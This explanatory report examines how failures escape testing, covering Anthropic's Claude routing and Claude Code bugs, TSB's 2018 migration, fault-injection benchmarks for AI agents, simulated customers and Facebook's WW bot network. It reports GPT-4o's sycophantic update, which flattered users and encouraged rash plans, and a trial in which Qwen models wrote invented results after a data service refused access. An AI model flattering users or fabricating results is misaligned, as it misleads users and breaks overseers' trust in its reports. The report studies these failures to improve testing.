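The small share of bad requests also makes the fault hard to detect statistically. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of an evaluation's questions correctly, but only 60% when requests go to the wrong server. If this happens to 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points. Two runs of 1,000 different questions can easily differ by 3.5 points through chance alone, so nobody would notice the drop. Even in the worst hour, it would have been only 3.2 points. Each run would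 need about 480,000 questions to reduce the margin of error to 0.16 points, though fewer would do if both runs used the same questions.

The errors were spread unevenly across users because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's next requests were likely to go there too, so one user could have had repeated problems while another had none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

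This made the complaints hard to interpret. They described different symptoms on different models at different rates, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company calling them a "confusing mix of reports". Every model draws some complaints every day, so engineers at first took these for normal variation. Privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users had not chosen to report. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing fault began, Anthropic announced that it had found the causes and taken steps against each. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

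### Copying the layout and the scale

TSB's load balancer and Anthropic's routing both sent requests to the wrong one of two places, so a test system with only one destination could not have shown either fault. A small copy can close this gap, provided it has at least two of everything the live system chooses between. For a bank's assistant, that might mean the main model, the backup and both connections to them. The extra hardware or rental would cost little compared with a full-size replica.

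The settings are harder to get right. TSB's design was sound, so a replica built from the design documents would have had two small data centres that matched each other and passed the test. To reproduce the fault, engineers would have had to copy the settings from the live machines. TSB did not have a full record of these settings because in February 2018 it had dropped its requirement for SABIS to provide a complete set of configuration documents. In this situation, testing on the live platform may be cheaper and more reliable than building a faithful copy.

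Catching Anthropic's compiler bug would have required an even closer copy, with the same chips, the same software and a similar mix of work. Anthropic can afford such a copy, but it would have to maintain one for each kind of hardware, and the bug was sensitive to debugging tools, which suggests that a team could still miss it. The company decided to also run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These evaluations need no copy of the hardware, and Anthropic supplies the questions, so a wrong answer harms no customer.

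A bank that rents its model cannot copy the model company's servers, but it can do the same thing from outside. It could send the live model a few hundred questions about fees and deadlines every hour and compare the replies with the correct answers. Because of sticky routing, it should send the questions through many separate sessions. Otherwise, they might all go to a healthy server while a third of the bank's customers are using a faulty one.

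Reproducing the load from a full customer base is more expensive. TSB ran a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, or about one for every 3,250 customers. Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* quotes Slaughter and May's finding that the live trials were too small to reveal problems that would arise with all customers. Artificial load can partly make up for a small trial, but only if managers accept unwelcome results. When internet banking missed its original target in the load tests, TSB lowered the target, according to Tech Monitor. IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, found that the tests had not provided the necessary evidence of capacity, according to QA Financial's *Complexity and lack of testing led to TSB chaos, says IBM report*.

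A copy that could serve every TSB customer would have cost roughly as much as a second production platform. IBM described a cheaper approach from an earlier project, in which a bank opened its new platform to the project team, then to staff, then to selected customers and finally to everyone. Each stage is a larger test than the last, and a fault affects only the people already on the platform, but the bank has to run two platforms side by side for months. Slaughter and May accepted that moving everyone at once is the fastest, cheapest and simplest method, but considered thorough testing essential for a bank that chooses it.

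A copy of the computer platform, however large, would not have included the telephones. TSB had prepared for up to 50% more calls than usual, but demand on the call centres roughly quadrupled because customers who could not log in rang the bank and each call took longer than normal. Configuration errors had left only about a quarter of the phone lines working. Callers who reached the automated menu waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. Many customers went to their branch, where the new software was crashing and queues formed.

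To test this chain of events, TSB would have had to include its call centre and branches in the exercise as well as the software. It could have tested the phone lines separately and cheaply by having a machine dial them all at once. A digital twin could also have estimated the queue, given a reasonable guess at how many locked-out customers would ring. That number is hard to guess, but a planner who considered half of all logins failing would have seen that preparing for 50% more calls was not enough.

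### Requests and situations that testers leave out

Anthropic received another run of complaints in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three product changes. Two of these show how a test can run the right software in the wrong situations.

One fault came from a change meant to save money when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. Claude Code keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning, and the new version was supposed to clear the old parts of this record once, at that point. Because of a bug, it cleared them at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

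The change had passed several code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. To trigger the bug, someone had to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it. A programmer can do this just by taking a lunch break, but a test script normally runs without pausing. Engineers could easily have tested this case by setting a test system's clock forward, but they would have had to think of it first. Replaying real sessions, including the pauses between messages, would have covered the case without anyone having to anticipate it.

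Anthropic's staff were also using a slightly different product from its customers. An internal-only experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic has since decided that more of its staff should use exactly the version that customers have. This improves fidelity with little effort, but those employees will no longer try out new features before release.

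The other change was an instruction telling the model to keep its messages short, including a limit of 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and found a 3% drop on one of them. The original tests were too narrow. As a remedy, Anthropic now plans to run a broad set for each model every time it changes Claude Code's instructions, which takes computing time and delays each change.

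Anthropic seems to have learned only some of the lessons of 2025. In 2026, it could confirm immediately that its servers were not the cause, whereas the year before it had taken weeks to find the faults there. But its evaluations and internal use again failed to reproduce the problem at first, and engineers again struggled to tell the complaints from the usual ones, because each change affected different users at different times. The company began to investigate in early March and made the last fix on 20 April. It has promised gradual releases, and longer trial periods for any change that might make the model less capable.

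An exercise can also be based on too short an incident. TSB had rehearsed for a major incident, but its practice events assumed that staff would solve the problem within a few days, and its incident playbooks covered only the first 48 hours. Many of the real problems lasted for weeks. The bank did not have enough people to deal with the complaints and took almost a year to work through them. Only senior executives had taken part in the rehearsals.

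Few organisations could run an exercise for several weeks, but a tabletop exercise can skip ahead. The organisers could describe the first morning, then the tenth day, then the sixth week, and ask each time who is answering the phones and what the bank is telling customers who have missed a mortgage payment. This would take an afternoon and would not reproduce the exhaustion of a real incident, but it would show whether a plan covers more than the first two days.

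### A live test that users liked

Even a very realistic test can miss a fault if the organisers measure the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

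OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before its full release. The offline evaluations, in which the model answers prepared questions, generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people. It looked at how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which answers they preferred when shown two side by side, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the new model.

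The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before its release. They said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release checks tested for it. The company weighed the testers' vague concerns against favourable test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

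Like Netflix's experiments, OpenAI's test was a comparison on real users, but it could not detect this fault as reliably. When a Netflix video doesn't start, the viewer is worse off and the count of video starts falls. A person who is told that a rash decision is brave may also be worse off, but is quite likely to click thumbs up. A test with a hundred times as many users would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, and given OpenAI a stronger reason to release it.

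OpenAI had also added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it then used the same kind of clicks to help judge the updated model. The company believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. When a model has learned to earn approval, a high approval score is weak evidence of quality, because the score would rise whether the answers had become more helpful or merely more flattering.

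OpenAI noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching how people used the new model and what they said about it. It is unclear why feedback revealed the problem after the release when feedback in the small test had concealed it. Perhaps a few people received such absurd praise that they complained in writing, and the small test had too few of these cases for them to stand out. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. TSB could not return to the Lloyds platform once its own had gone live, so it had much more reason to find its faults beforehand.

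OpenAI needed a measure of sycophancy. A better copy of ChatGPT would not have helped, because the A/B test already used the real model and real users. Sycophancy is fairly easy to measure. Testers can, for example, present the same poor business plan as their own and as a stranger's, and check whether the model praises it more when they say it is theirs. After the rollback, OpenAI began to add sycophancy evaluations to its checks. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when the A/B results are good, to give more weight to its expert testers, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before everyone else.

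The drawback of giving testers' impressions this much weight is that experts will sometimes dislike a harmless change of tone, and a company that stops for every such doubt will delay good updates. OpenAI could ask uneasy testers what specifically they suspect is wrong and then test for that, which might take days rather than weeks.

The bank would have the same difficulty if it tested wrong answers on live customers and judged the result by their satisfaction. A customer told that a transfer abroad costs £5 will be happier than one told the true fee of £25, at least until the statement arrives, so the faulty assistant would score higher than the correct one. The bank would have to check the replies against its own list of fees and follow the customers long enough to include the day they find out what they paid.

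## Injecting faults into AI agents that serve simulated customers

If software plays the customers, the bank can quote them wrong fees without costing anybody money, and it can repeat the same failure a thousand times. Researchers have built many test beds for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a booking system or a customer database. Some test beds only inject faults, and others only simulate customers. The bank needs both, so it has to combine evidence from separate experiments.

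### Breaking an agent's tools

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gave agents 20 small tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. One sample task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob. The invented database has two flights, priced at 500 and 300. Afterwards, a program checks whether Bob has a confirmed booking on the cheaper flight. The agent's wording and the steps it took do not affect the score.

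Another program sits between the agent and its tools and interferes with some of the calls. The target rate is 17.5% in the runs with mixed faults. The faults include timeouts, rate limits (refusals because the agent has sent too many requests), incomplete replies, renamed data fields and out-of-date information. Gupta also reworded some of the instructions and ran every task twice, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. The 1,280 runs cost less than $10 in total.

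Gupta compared two ways of organising an agent. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning about the next step and calling a tool. A Reflexion agent also writes a critique of its failures and uses it in the next attempt. Faults lowered the success rate of Reflexion agents by 10 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for ReAct agents. Reflexion agents recovered from 35 of 52 faults (67.3%) and ReAct agents from 38 of 47 (80.9%). Reflexion agents also needed more extra tool calls per fault, 1.8 compared with 1.2.

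Gupta thinks ReAct did better because its retrying is simpler. That may be right, but the samples are small, and chance could explain the difference in recovery, which has a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 31 percentage points. The ranking of faults is no more certain, because only four runs separate the least harmful fault from the most harmful. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs when the only faults were timeouts and in 75 of 80 when they were rate limits.

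The simulated timeouts in ReliabilityBench are also safer to retry after than real ones, because each timeout replaces the tool call and nothing has happened yet. When a real payment system times out, the payment may already have gone through, and an agent that retries may send the money twice. If the bank copied this design, it would reward its assistant for retrying without checking whether the payment had gone through. The bank should include timeouts in which the payment succeeds but the confirmation is lost, then check the account for duplicates.

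### Faults that look like answers

Gupta counted only explicit error messages as faults, so the recovery rates leave out incomplete or outdated replies, which agents seem to handle worst. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations faced 12 types of fault, ten times each. They passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those in which it returned poor data.

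AgentChaos, a tool for testing agents, injects 65 different faults into the language model's replies, which is where a problem at the model company would affect the bank's assistant. In tests on coding, mathematics and general knowledge, the success rate fell by up to about 50 percentage points. Truncation, which cuts a reply to 30% of its length, was more harmful than server errors and timeouts. Agents' software usually detects server errors and timeouts and tries again, but the rest of the system treats a truncated reply as a complete answer. If the bank's assistant explained a fee and then the exceptions to it, the customer would see only the fee. Truncation is also hard to trace afterwards, and attempts to diagnose it were right only 4.3% of the time.

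Some companies divide a job among several agents, which adds places where information can go missing. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with the messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% produced no immediate warning. The figure was 76.2% when the fault was a message missing part of its content.

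How the agents were connected mattered more than which model they used. In a flat layout, 53.0% of runs succeeded despite a fault, compared with about 3% when the agents worked in sequence or in a hierarchy. The flat layout helped mainly when an agent could still get the missing evidence by another route. In matched runs, switching to the flat layout turned 19% to 27% of the failures into successes, while changing the model did so for at most 4.5%. So if the bank has one agent write answers and another check them, it should let the checker read the list of fees directly and not just the first agent's summary.

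A small delay may also have large effects in such a system. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed a single model reply by one second in a group of agents that write software. The whole job took an average of 48 seconds longer, though the median increase was about 14 seconds. Agents write something different each time, so the length of a job varies even without a fault, and a few unusually long runs could account for much of that average. Before the bank attributes a delay to an injected fault, it should run the healthy system often enough to know how much its timing varies.

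### The same error in a different place

A test can inject a realistic fault in an unrealistic way. When a tool fails, an agent has to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied how 13 open models chose among these options when the error appeared in different parts of the conversation.

Normally, the error appears in the message that returns the tool's result. After a temporary error delivered this way, five of the six models in the main part of the first experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. When the researchers instead removed the failed call and described the same error in a note attached to the user's request, those five models responded correctly almost every time.

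An agent should stop after a permanent error, such as a refusal of access. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases when it received the ordinary error. The researchers then tried a note explaining that another attempt would not help. The model stopped in only 2% of cases when they removed the failed call and attached the note to the earlier request, but it stopped every time when they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it.

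A test bed that describes faults in its own notes can therefore overstate or understate how well an agent handles them. The bank might conclude that its assistant reliably retries a failed card freeze, when in live service it usually gives up. The way a fault is delivered may also affect whether an agent is honest. In a small trial with a coding agent, a data service refused access. With the ordinary error, Qwen3-8B wrote a file of invented results in two of six runs and Qwen3-32B in three of six. With a note after the failed call, both models reported the problem in every run.

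These models have at most 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The extreme results for stopping came from Llama models, while the other models did about equally well, on average, with either note. A larger model might be less sensitive, but the bank does not need to find out if it saves a real failure exactly as it reached the assistant and injects that. AgentChaos comes close to this by interfering at the network connection, so the agent's own software processes the false reply as it would a real one.

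Other researchers have tried to choose more realistic faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of faults on incidents in 1,774 public software projects, and distinguishes permanent, temporary and intermittent faults. *When Simulation Lies* uses 22 types of disturbance, each taken from a documented failure, such as a wrongly set timeout that leaves an agent waiting forever. Public reports probably contain too few silent faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before reporting it. The bank's own incident records have the same bias, but they do concern the bank's systems.

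### A customer played by a language model

ReliabilityBench gives the agent one written instruction, with no customer who might grow impatient or argue. τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes a customer played by a language model. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The simulated customer receives private instructions, for example to exchange a suitcase for the same one in red. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up the order and follow the company's rules. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer all the required information.

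This closed loop could show things that mirrored traffic and OpenAI's replay leave out, if the simulated customer behaves like a real one. τ-bench does not inject faults, but the agents make enough mistakes without them for researchers to compare how people and simulators respond.

### When people take the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks with the same agent, which was based on GPT-5.2. The researchers then compared the people's conversations with those of 31 simulators.

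They summarised the comparison in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four of the scores concern the customer's behaviour. For each habit, such as being polite, the researchers calculated:

likeness = 2 × the smaller rate ÷ (simulator's rate + people's rate) × 100

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its likeness score for politeness is 2 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3 × 100 ≈ 48. The other two scores measure whether the agent succeeds equally often with simulated and human customers, and whether both rate it similarly. The table shows the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and two others. The scores for people come from comparing groups of people with one another.

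| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style of writing | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 31.5 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 84.4 |
| Questions and doubts | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Overall index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 71.2 |

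Much of the simulated customers' overall gap of almost 17 points has little to do with failure exercises. Style accounts for about 42% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, and reactions to errors account for only 6%. A bank choosing a simulator for an exercise should look at the separate scores, because Qwen3-235B has the best style score in the table of selected models (60.8) but nearly the worst score for reactions to errors (56.3).

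However, a high score for reactions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers counted emotional words, accusations and changes of plan in all the customer's messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. A simulator could score well by complaining at the wrong moments. The behaviour is also rare, with people using emotional words in only 1.3% of their messages in a subset of 50 tasks.

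People sometimes called the agent ridiculous or asked why it couldn't just waive a fee, while simulators were more likely to politely suggest an alternative. GPT-4o changed its plan in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

In one airline task, the agent opened a booking for the wrong trip, although the customer had supplied the number. The person playing the customer wrote that it was the wrong reservation, gave another number, and then rejected that one too, becoming blunter each time. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for not knowing the right number, then told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip.

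In a failure exercise, such cooperation could hide the fault. If the bank's assistant confused two accounts, a simulated customer might accept the change and end the conversation normally. A real customer might object, ring the call centre or post a complaint, and the bank would want to know whether its staff could cope. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often simulators behave this way.

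Simulated customers also make the agent's job easier even before a fault is injected. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's messages. In a task about returning an air purifier, GPT-4o gave the required details in full sentences and finished in three turns, while a person took eight. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

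People were not reliable judges of the agent's work either. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failed. Some of these disagreements may come from known errors in τ-bench's tasks and scoring, but in others the customer may have been satisfied with a wrong order. An exercise that relied on complaints would miss those failures.

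### Hard tasks, easy tasks and dialects

The choice of simulator can affect a result as much as many faults do. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and in 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. That difference of nearly 9 percentage points is larger than the drop Gupta measured when ReAct agents' tools failed. The bank should therefore use the same simulator for runs with and without a fault, and repeat the comparison with other simulators.

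The researchers also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had grouped these tasks by how many times out of five the agent succeeded with a simulated customer, with three tasks for each score from zero to five. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers but 39.0% of the time with people.

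Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five attempts about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of the "impossible" tasks would also have looked easier in a second round of simulation. This cannot explain the drop from 60% to 39% on the moderately hard tasks. The agent succeeded 67.8% of the time across all 115 shop tasks with the same simulated customer, so chance would have pulled the 60% rate slightly up. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could change the success rate a lot.

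In a failure exercise, moderately hard tasks are the main danger. A transfer that needs one extra security check might seem to survive a fault in simulation and then fail with real customers. On the hardest tasks, simulation could make the bank too pessimistic, which might lead it to withdraw a service that some customers could still use.

The mismatch also differed between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues averaged the gap between simulated and human success rates across difficulty levels and found a mismatch of 11.7 points for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 20.3 for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded in fewer of the second group's tasks, 39.4% against 50.6%. Among people aged 18 to 34, the mismatch was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 13.0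 for speakers of Standard American English.

If the bank relied on one standard simulated customer, it could underestimate the harm to people whom its assistant already serves badly. Telling a simulator to imitate a dialect may produce a caricature. The bank could instead compare its simulated results with conversations from a range of real customers, and recruit people from the groups where the two differ most.

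### Paid participants and older models

The people in both studies were volunteers or paid participants playing a role, so they are imperfect substitutes for customers. Somebody pretending to have lost a suitcase has little reason to get angry and can forget about it when the session ends. Real customers with frozen accounts would probably react more strongly. If so, the studies understate how unrealistic the simulators are. The participants also had little reason to try to cheat the agent, which customers of a real shop run by an AI agent have done.

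Playing a role can also exaggerate the difference. Participants had to follow written instructions, and someone who overlooks a line may fail the task even though the agent did nothing wrong. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Real customers also make some of these mistakes, such as misunderstanding a question, but they don't need instructions to know what they want, so the success rates with people may be too low.

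Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had played their role badly. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If the participants in rejected conversations tended to be terse or confused, discarding those conversations would have made people seem more like simulators than they are.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation of the study by Seshadri and colleagues, whose agent was GPT-4o, from May 2024. Zhou and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.2 and still found a large gap. They also tried Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent with five simulators, and the simulators' ranking stayed largely the same, but they did not repeat the tests with people. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation.

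A better agent makes fewer mistakes, which gives customers less to react to in normal service but does not help in a failure exercise, where the organisers supply the mistakes. Using a newer model to play the customer might help. Within OpenAI's GPT series, the more capable models were generally more like people, but this did not hold reliably for other companies' models. The bank should therefore test the newest model against the bank's own records rather than assume it will make the best customer.

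### Training simulated customers on real ones

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person can make some of its behaviour less realistic. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as they had hoped, but it also expressed too much uncertainty and used fewer emotional words. Its score for reactions to errors fell from 73.6 to 50.1. *RealUserSim* describes a similar problem, in which models exaggerate the behaviour they are told to show, some much more than others.

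RealUserSim bases its simulated users on 7,275 behaviour profiles extracted from more than 14,000 real conversations in WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI's researchers also used. Its developers found that ordinary simulators matched real users' style only 6% to 8% of the time. The profiles should make the language more varied, but WildChat's users were talking to a general chatbot, so their conversations may not show how someone behaves when a bank has lost a payment.

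Tests of realism can also measure the wrong thing. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, had two graduate students rate how human the simulated messages seemed. These ratings can reveal awkward or inconsistent messages, but not whether a real customer would have given up by that point.

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) directly tested how people respond to worse service. They asked 897 paid participants to shop for clothes with an AI assistant and randomly assigned about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, went off topic and searched a degraded version of the catalogue. The average frustration score was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one, and the average satisfaction score was 0.23 with the bad assistant and 0.38 with the good one. Participants also accepted fewer recommendations from the bad assistant,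 though that difference could have been due to chance.

The researchers built three simulators. The first had only written instructions, including one to leave if too annoyed. The second also received three similar real conversations as examples at every turn. The third was a model trained on the real conversations. To test the second and third simulators on an unfamiliar assistant, the researchers took the examples and training data only from conversations with the good assistant, then connected both simulators to the bad one.

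Both showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a shorter account also titled *ConvApparel*, report that the simulator given only written instructions remained unnaturally polite and patient. These results are encouraging for the bank because it has plenty of conversations from normal service but few from serious failures.

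The better simulators were still easy to recognise as artificial. A trained classifier identified nearly all their conversations, and a much simpler program that used only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. That may not matter if simulated customers give up when real ones would. A bigger weakness is that a language model rated how frustrated the simulators were. Its ratings correlated only weakly with people's own reports (about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement), although human observers did no better. For an exercise, the bank would do better to compare behaviour it can count, such as how many customers repeat a question, ask for a person or leave.

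### Comparing both kinds of customer under the same fault

ConvApparel is the closest of these experiments to a failure exercise with both real and simulated customers. But its bad assistant was unhelpful throughout, and participants knew they were testing a prototype that might perform poorly. The assistant did not become slow halfway through a purchase, fail to take a payment or confidently state a false price after weeks of good service. The two τ-bench studies compared people with simulators but did not inject faults, and ReliabilityBench injected faults but had no real or simulated customers. None of these studies tested whether simulated customers would make a service look better able to withstand an outage than it is, though that is a reasonable inference.

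The studies of normal service cannot settle the question, because an exercise measures how much a fault changes the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank's assistant solves 75% of simulated customers' problems and 64% of real ones'. During a fault, the rates fall to 65% and 40%. Then:

error in the estimated effect = drop with simulated customers − drop with people = 10 − 24 = −14 points

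The simulated exercise underestimates the damage by more than half. If the rate with people had fallen to 54%, both drops would have been 10 points, and the exercise would have measured the fault's effect correctly despite the gap in normal service. So a simulator that is too easy to please can still be useful, as long as it overstates the rate by the same number of points during a fault as in normal service.

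Some questions, such as whether the assistant reports that a card freeze has timed out, depend much less on the customer. The bank can test this thousands of times, using several simulators and wording the request in different ways. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for such broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions hold.

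To measure the missing drop, the bank could randomly assign people and simulators to a healthy or a faulty assistant. With 400 conversations in each of the four groups and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the drops for people and simulators would be about 10 percentage points. Many more simulated conversations, which are cheap, would reduce it to about 7 points, but reducing it much further would require more people. The faulty assistant could quote false fees to paid participants as well as reply slowly, because their accounts would be invented, but the bank should tell them afterwards which answers were wrong.

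## A simulated social network, and a vending shop run both in simulation and for real

Each simulated customer in τ-bench talks to one agent and then disappears. A long failure involves more people, and they affect one another. For example, an overcharged customer warns others, a supplier stops delivering, and a mistake in March causes another in May. Facebook tried to simulate a whole community of interacting people. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulated a vending business and then ran real ones, so the simulation can be roughly compared with the real businesses.

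### Bots on Facebook's real code

In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) described WW, a small simulated version of its social network. Every user in WW is a bot, a program that controls a test account and can post, search, and send messages and friend requests. In one example, bots try to buy guns or drugs so that engineers can see whether they get past the safeguards (Facebook, 2020).

The bots run on the real network's code, not a simulation of it, so a message from one bot to another passes through the same code as a real user's message. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, contrast this with a traditional simulation, whose builders would first have had to model a system with hundreds of millions of lines of code.

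To study scams, engineers need at least one scammer bot and one possible victim. The scammer bot learns by trial and error, earning a reward when it finds suitable targets, while the targets follow fixed rules. A layer of software called the mechanism controls what each bot can see and do. Engineers can change the mechanism without altering Facebook's own code, for example to hide likely victims from scammers, and measure how much harder scamming becomes.

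The bots ran on the same infrastructure as real users, so Facebook used the platform's existing privacy rules and the limits in the mechanism to stop bots from contacting real people. Bots that posted or sent messages mostly needed an artificial network of friends. The system also had to recognise bots to exclude their activity from Facebook's usage figures.

This protects people from the bots, but both groups still depend on the same machines. Ahlgren and colleagues recognised that bots could crash the live service or use too much of its computing power. A setting like WW is therefore a poor place to rehearse an outage, because switching off a shared database would affect real users too. It is much better suited to faults that engineers can confine to the bots, such as a wave of scams or a safeguard that no longer works on test accounts.

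### Realistic software and modelled people

Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism, which is how far a simulation uses the real system, from end-user realism, which is how faithfully the bots imitate people. WW's platform realism was high but incomplete. In the 2020 version, the bots called Facebook's internal code directly, without opening the app or sending requests over the web. WW would therefore have missed a broken button, or the extra requests an app sends when a reply is late.

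The code did not make the simulated users realistic, so engineers had to model how people behave and needed a way to measure whether they had succeeded. How much realism mattered depended on the fault. In tests of Facebook's Messenger, bots that sent one another messages at regular intervals were good enough, because certain bugs show up as a drop in the number of messages. A test of protection against scams needs convincing scammers and victims who respond as real people would, which the researchers called challenging.

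They also examined Facebook's most damaging bugs and found that as many as 25% were "social", meaning they arose from interactions between users. At least 10% of these had an automatic check that a system like WW could use to recognise them. If the 25% is right, that is at least 2.5% of the most damaging bugs, which is useful at Facebook's scale but a small part of the problem.

### What the builders could check

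By 2021, Facebook's researchers were calling WW a "cyber-cyber digital twin", a software system that simulates another. Ahlgren, Bojarczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Facebook's Cyber-Cyber and Cyber-Physical Digital Twins*, explain that such a twin both draws on the original's behaviour and influences it. The name suits WW's software better than its bots. The software changes whenever Facebook's code does, but a new kind of scam on the real network does not appear in WW until somebody builds or trains a bot that attempts it.

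A digital twin should also predict what the real system will do. In 2020, Ahlgren and colleagues listed both prediction and how to measure bots' realism among their open problems. *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins* treats measurement as central to WW because it affects both how engineers use a simulated result and how they validate it. It adds that measurement matters more as companies let simulations make decisions automatically.

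*Testing of and with Cyber-cyber Digital Twins* (Harman and Bojarczuk, 2022) describes such twins as having "inherently unknowable test oracles", meaning that nobody can say in advance what the correct output is. It recommends metamorphic testing, in which engineers compare several runs whose results should differ in a known way. For example, if engineers remove half the scammer bots and the number of scams rises, something is probably wrong. This can expose an inconsistent simulation, but a consistent one may still predict real people's behaviour poorly.

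No published case seems to show Facebook using WW to predict how people would respond to a change, then making the change and comparing the results. A new restriction might halve the success of scammer bots, but human scammers might still find a way around it within a week.

The closest thing to a check against live data tests how the software responds. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that turns Facebook's records into tests. Each record contains the type of content a user posted, how another user reported it, what a human reviewer decided and what Facebook's systems then did, such as deleting the post. Bots repeat the post, the report and the reviewer's decision, and the tool checks whether the systems take the same action as in the record.

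From 3 million records, the tool produced 2,464 candidate tests and eventually 39 finished ones, which passed 99.84% of the time. The researchers had kept only tests that passed reliably, so this figure does not measure how often WW would match a randomly chosen live case. The reviewer was also a bot that repeated a recorded decision, so the tests could show that Facebook still deletes a post when a reviewer tells it to, but not how human reviewers would cope with ten times as many reports.

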